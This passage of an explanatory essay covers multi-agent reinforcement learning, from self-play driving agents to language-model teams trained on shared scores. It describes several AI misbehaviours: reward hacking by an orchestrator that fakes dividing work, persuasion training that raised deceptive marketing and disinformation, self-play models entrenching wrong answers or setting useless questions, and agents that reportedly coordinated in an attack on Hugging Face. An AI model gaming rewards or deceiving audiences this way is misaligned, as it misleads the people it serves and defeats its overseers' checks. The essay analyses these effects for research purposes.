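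Two things make the tie hard to interpret. TerraZero's network is about a hundred times larger than SPACeR's and was trained on 32 graphics processors instead of one, so better rewards may not be the reason it caught up. The test also gives higher scores for matching the recorded driving. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and SPACeR drove straight on, which was legal and safe but scored badly.

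Wu and colleagues trained one version of TerraZero only on American maps and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Its realism score was 0.747, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training maps included Singapore. The map includes the direction of each lane, and the reward for following the lane teaches the agent to drive on the correct side. The two cars on the narrow road would need no recordings if their map showed which side to use, but maps often don't show other conventions, such as who should back up when two cars meet on a single-lane bridge.

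TerraZero depended less on its source of maps than spiced self-play did. A version trained on only five artificial towns averaged a realism score of 0.720 across the test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best version. Spiced self-play did badly with few scenes, but it also took its starting positions and destinations from those scenes. A simulator that varies starting positions and destinations may need fewer maps.

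Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, went further and wrote separate rewards for each type of road user. Pedestrians no longer have to follow lanes, and lose points for walking in the road or at an unnatural speed. Cyclists may ride near the edge of the lane. Cars get double the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. In an earlier edition of the realism test, SHRED scored 0.631, against 0.632 for TerraZero, 0.619 for Gigaflow and 0.604 for a version of SHRED that treated all road users alike. But that version also used the same physics for every type and shared more of the network between them, so the difference between the two versions doesn't come from the rewards alone.

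SPACeR, TerraZero and SHRED share several researchers, so the later systems are not independent attempts to outperform the earlier one. The group moved from a resource-intensive model of human behaviour to more detailed rewards and more varied simulated traffic. This shifts the work from collecting data to setting rewards, such as the penalty a pedestrian receives for stepping off the kerb.

All of these drivers receive exact positions from the simulator, whereas an end-to-end driver must work from camera images. SHRED's discussion of related work describes TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play driver to an existing vision network to produce an end-to-end driver without human demonstrations. This could let a driver trained in a simplified world perceive the real one, but the driver still wouldn't learn which conventions people follow there.

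### A test with people who react

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train four driving agents with the same simulator, maps, network and amount of training. Two would get the simple reward of +1 and −1, and two would get the full list of written terms. One agent in each pair would also have an anchor. People in a driving simulator would then encounter all four without knowing which was which.

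Such a test could be quite small. If the at-fault collision rates with people were 2.1 and 0.7 per cent, as with replayed traffic, about 1,100 encounters with each driver would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At nine seconds per encounter, each driver would need less than three hours of driving. If the rates were 3.8 and 2.8 per cent, as in the difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, each would need about 5,000 encounters. The numbers actually needed would be somewhat higher, because encounters with the same person are not independent.

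If the anchor helps only the driver with the simple reward, written terms can replace human data. If it also helps the driver with the full list, the recordings contain something the designers left out of the list. The written terms might still help an anchored driver, for example by keeping it on the road.

The encounters should include situations where the map doesn't determine who goes first, such as a narrow gap between parked cars. They should also include the Tartu yielding tests with a person in one of the cars, since the drivers in those tests coordinated perfectly with each other while often ignoring the traffic code. Running the test in two countries would show whether an anchor from one transfers to the other. At some residential junctions in Tartu, the car from the right has priority, a rule that a driver anchored to American recordings may never have seen in use.

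Collisions on real roads are too rare for researchers to compare drivers quickly by counting them. Researchers could instead count how often a safety driver has to take over and how often other road users brake hard or swerve. The second count matters because a driver trained by self-play can avoid collisions by relying on others to make room.

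## Teams of language models trained on a score

Before it is trained to act, a language model can already write a message in English, put numbers in order and describe how a team might divide its work. The agents that learned *Pong* or hide-and-seek started with no such knowledge. If this knowledge carries over into behaviour, a team of language models should need fewer reward terms than OpenAI Five and less recorded human play than the *Diplomacy* agents. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this prediction.

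### How a team learns from one score

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far. The tokens can form a line of reasoning, a message to another agent or a command to a tool such as a search engine.

Many recent training methods build on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, apply the comparison to whole teams:

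1. Eight teams attempt the same problem independently.
2. A program gives each team a score.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It makes the tokens of above-average teams more likely and those of below-average teams less likely.

If $R_g$ is the score of team $g$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, every token that any member of team $g$ wrote receives the weight

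$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one team scores 1 and seven score 0, the successful team's tokens get a weight of about 2.65 and the others' tokens about −0.38. If all eight teams get the same score, every weight is 0 and the problem teaches the model nothing.

The designer also chooses whether the agents share a score or each get their own, and whether they are copies of one model or several different models. With copies, training on any agent's tokens updates the same network, so all the agents pick up a habit that helps one of them. Separate models can specialise, but each needs its own update.

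### Four agents and four numbers

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, repeats one of Jha and colleagues' experiments at a small scale. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each receive a whole number from 1 to 99. Each agent sees only its own number and its teammates' names, but it can send messages and read its inbox. The team succeeds if at least one agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. For 5, 26, 5 and 78, the correct answer is 5, 5, 26, 78.

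The reward has two terms. Let $S$ be 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise, let $T$ be the number of tokens the team wrote, and let $T_{\max}$ be its allowance of 36,864 tokens. The reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

A successful team that uses half its allowance therefore gets 0.875. Sending a message earns nothing in itself. The Chinese technology news site Zhidongxi reported the results of 75 updates, each based on 256 team attempts, in 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026):

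| Average per team attempt | First five updates | Last five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.56% | 82.34% |
| Tokens written | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages sent | 3.48 | 6.28 |
| Messages to the whole team | 2.38 | 5.73 |
| Teams in which every agent broadcast exactly once | 4.06% | 18.20% |

The trained team also solved 26 of 32 new problems. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 65 and 91 per cent. A team trained in a shorter run of 50 updates on different hardware reached 60.9 per cent.

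The agents learned to share information because the reward included a term for success. By the end of training they sent almost twice as many messages, although every message used up tokens and none earned a reward directly. Learning started slowly because all eight teams failed on 62.5 per cent of the early problems, which left no successful attempts to compare with the failures.

The token penalty had little influence at that stage. At the average early length, it lowers a successful team's reward by only 0.09, whereas a team that fails loses the whole reward. The penalty matters more once all eight teams solve a problem, because their rewards then differ only by length. Suppose four successful teams use 6,000 tokens each and four use 10,000. Their rewards are 0.959 and 0.932, but after division by the standard deviation in Jha and colleagues' formula, the weights are +1 and −1, so even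 a small penalty can create a strong incentive to be brief.

Jha and colleagues apply the penalty only to successful teams because penalizing failures would reward a failing team for giving up early. More than nine teams in ten fail early in training anyway, so the easiest way to raise the score at that stage would be to write nothing. The *Pong* agents that did not serve similarly avoided a penalty by not playing.

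The fall in tokens may not be entirely due to the token penalty. A team that shares its numbers promptly also finishes sooner, so the success term alone could shorten attempts. Jha and colleagues kept the penalty in all their comparison runs, and a run without it would separate the two effects.

智东西 also compares eight attempts per problem early in training with a single attempt at the end. The eight attempts solved 37.5 per cent of problems and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. The single attempt solved 82.3 per cent with roughly one-thirteenth as many tokens. This comparison excludes the tokens used in training, where the 75 updates took 19,200 attempts, or between 150 and 250 million tokens at these lengths.

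### Team scores and individual scores

In their own version of the experiment, Jha and colleagues trained teams for 200 updates and compared a shared reward with other ways to learn from the same number of attempts. The success rate was 93 per cent with the shared reward, 13 per cent when each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, and 35 per cent when teams learned by imitating successful teams.

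The agents with individual rewards gradually stopped sending their numbers. Sharing a number uses tokens and helps only the other agents, so each agent does better by waiting and reading. When all wait, none can complete the list. This is a social dilemma like those in the orchard games, and it appeared even though all four agents were copies of one model that had learned from human text about cooperation.

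With the shared reward, about 80 per cent of teams ended up with a simple routine in which every agent broadcast its number once. Early in training, few teams did this, but those that did succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages. Training compared teams with each other, so it reinforced the routine even though the reward had no term for it. The prompt included an example of a broadcast, so the agents did not have to invent one.

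The method compares whole teams instead of assigning credit to individual agents. Suppose three agents broadcast once, the fourth repeats its message five times, and the team succeeds. The repeated messages get the same positive weight as the useful ones. But other teams that repeat messages sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so over many attempts the effects of needless repetition largely cancel out, and the token penalty makes repeating slightly worse than not repeating. Unlike a difference reward, the method doesn't require estimating what the team would have scored without each agent. However, it gives useful and useless actions within one attempt the same weight, so training needs many attempts to separate their effects.

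Larger teams are harder to coordinate. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability 0.9, a given agent collects all the numbers with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ in a team of four, but only $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$ in a team of sixteen. Jha and colleagues tested their four-agent policy in larger teams without retraining it. With eight agents, it succeeded more than twenty times as often as the policy trained by imitation, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

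In their other task, each agent explores its own copy of a branching maze, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds the exit. A teammate's report helps an agent earn its own reward in this task, and agents with individual rewards did about as well as agents with a shared one. Whether the designer has to change the reward depends on the game, as with the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

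Several independent agents have a good chance of finding the exit, so the maze also tests whether the agents help each other. If one agent succeeds with probability 0.4, at least one of four independent agents does so with probability $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. Trained teams of six beat six independently trained agents by about seven percentage points. With messages switched off, teams of four did 19 points worse, mainly because the agents tended to search the same branches. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so agents without messages did much worse when the exit lay behind the third door, while communicating agents did about equally well wherever it was.

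In the maze, the language model's general knowledge was not enough to get training started. Agents that first learned from demonstrations improved with reinforcement learning. Those without demonstrations improved only modestly, and teams of them had no significant advantage over independent agents. Jha and colleagues used small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained each condition only once. The error margins come from repeated tests of one trained model, so another training run could change some of the results.

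Companies have started to train much larger models in teams. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* cites OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. The article connects this training with an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams without being told to. It doesn't show that the training caused the attack, but rewarding team success can make agents better at working together towards a goal nobody intended.

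### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for splitting work

Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, uses a more hierarchical arrangement. A main agent, called the orchestrator, can divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the orchestrator's reward as

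$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, depends on the outcome of the task. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for splitting up the work, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when subagents finish their parts. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training.

An example with invented numbers shows why Moonshot might want both extra terms. Suppose a question requires three searches. An orchestrator that does them in sequence answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. At first, it is worse at combining other agents' findings, so splitting the searches lowers this to 50 per cent. It could also start three subagents that do nothing useful and carry out the searches itself. Let each extra term be worth 0.2:

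| Behaviour | Outcome only | With reward for splitting | With both extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches in sequence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Real division of work | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Idle subagents, searches in sequence | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the orchestrator is rewarded only for the outcome, it has no incentive to practise splitting work. Adding a reward for splitting corrects this, but the orchestrator then earns the most reward by pretending to divide the work, which is reward hacking. A reward for finished parts makes real division the highest-scoring choice, though the orchestrator could still hand out trivial jobs that any subagent can finish.

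Reducing the extra terms to zero limits the damage from such tricks because, unlike the bonus in the corridor, the terms eventually stop rewarding the wrong behaviour. After that, training will push the orchestrator back towards working in sequence unless it divides work well enough to improve the outcome. The terms may still affect the final policy, because they determine what the orchestrator has practised by then.

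*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and found that running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. It measured the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with a moderate number. If an orchestrator spends eight minutes planning and combining results while four subagents need two minutes each, running the subagents together only cuts the total from 16 minutes to 10. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what Kimi's reward terms contributed.

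Training the subagents as well brings back the problem of credit assignment, because a shared reward also goes to subagents that contribute almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Researchers Train AI Agents to Share Complex Tasks* describes M-GRPO, a method from Imperial College London and Ant Group that evaluates each agent's contribution to the final answer and compares it with the average for agents in similar roles. The method can therefore update a subagent, which acts only when the main agent needs a tool, without measuring it against the main agent, which acts on every turn.

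### Winning over an audience

A program can check the answer in the sorting task. But companies and campaigns often want a language model to persuade people, and an audience may prefer a message that isn't true. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have about eight billion parameters.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each gave an opinion and chose one message. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, text feedback, the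 model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback on new products, candidates and articles. A win rate of 50 per cent means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally well.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
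|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

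El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across both models and both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article.

El and Zou's headline figures make the connection look tighter than it is. They report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales increase raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Their election figures pair a gain by Llama with increases in harmful content by Qwen. The large percentages also describe small shares. For example, disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 per cent, from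 17 posts in a thousand to about 48.

The cause is also unclear. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 to 57 per cent, depending on the method, although its win rate hardly changed. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Training a model on its own messages might make it less careful, however they were chosen. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from pleasing the audience.

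A simulated audience leaves out much of what deters real sellers from misleading customers. Its members saw the two messages but not the product description, so they couldn't catch a false claim, and they never had to use the product. Real customers can read reviews, return a disappointing purchase and remember who misled them. Language models may also be persuaded by different things than people are. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, but the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

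The experiment is still a good warning about outcome rewards for language models. A false claim that wins a customer earns the same reward as a true one, so honesty has to come from the model's earlier training or from the instructions. In this experiment, neither prevented the increase.

### When a model marks its own homework

Self-play can also give language models new problems. One model, the setter, writes questions for another, the solver, and the two are often copies of the same model. In the best case, the setter keeps writing questions at the edge of the solver's ability, as the hide-and-seek teams did for each other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that this kind of training works where something outside the model can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where nothing can.

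Without a checker, training can treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time. In a sample of nine answers, that wrong answer has a majority about 73 per cent of the time. Training rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority, so it gives the wrong answer more often, and its reward rises as the mistake becomes entrenched.

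Training here lacks the protection that self-play has in two-player zero-sum games, because all copies of the model gain by agreeing on a mistake. The wrong answer becomes a convention, like keeping left for the two cars.

The setter can also learn to write questions that teach the solver nothing. If it earns a reward whenever the solver's answers disagree, it can keep earning that reward by asking for a random number between 1 and 10, because the answers will keep varying. If it earns a reward only when the solver fails, it may write impossible questions. All the solver's attempts then get the same score, so comparing them provides no training signal.

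Another language model can act as the judge, but it may share the solver's errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that if the judge is from the same model family as the agents, both can drift together until the reward is meaningless.

Using a program to check answers can prevent some of these failures. For example, the setter might write a short piece of code and ask what it prints. Running the code gives the correct answer regardless of the models' answers. The setter can still keep writing the same kind of question, which is called diversity collapse, so the designer has to monitor the range of questions as well as the scores. The evidence covers only what researchers can measure, and many of the papers in the survey are only months old.

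### Does pretraining replace reward terms?

Pretraining on large amounts of text clearly helps. The sorting agents wrote understandable messages from the start and needed no reward to learn a language. A reward with two terms was enough, compared with 21 for OpenAI Five, but *Dota 2* is far harder than sorting four numbers, and the sorting prompt explained what to do. Even with pretraining and that prompt, the team succeeded in fewer than one attempt in fifteen without training on the score.

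To test whether pretraining replaces detailed reward terms, researchers could take saved versions of one model from different points in its pretraining and train each on the same task with the same prompt. They would train each version twice, once with the outcome reward alone and once with additional terms, such as a bonus for sharing a number. If pretraining replaces these terms, adding them should help less in versions with more pretraining. Repeating the test with invented words for the tools and instructions would show how much the agents depend on human language in particular.

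Researchers could also mix agents from separate training runs. Self-play agents in Hanabi did very badly in such teams. If language models take their conventions from human text instead, mixed teams should do nearly as well as teams that trained together. Teams that mix model families or include a person would be a harder test.

Success rates don't measure whether pretraining also preserves behaviour that the reward leaves out, such as honesty. Researchers could test this by adding a third group of models to El and Zou's sales task and deducting points for every false claim those models make. If models trained without this penalty were as truthful and sold as well as models trained with it, the penalty would be unnecessary.
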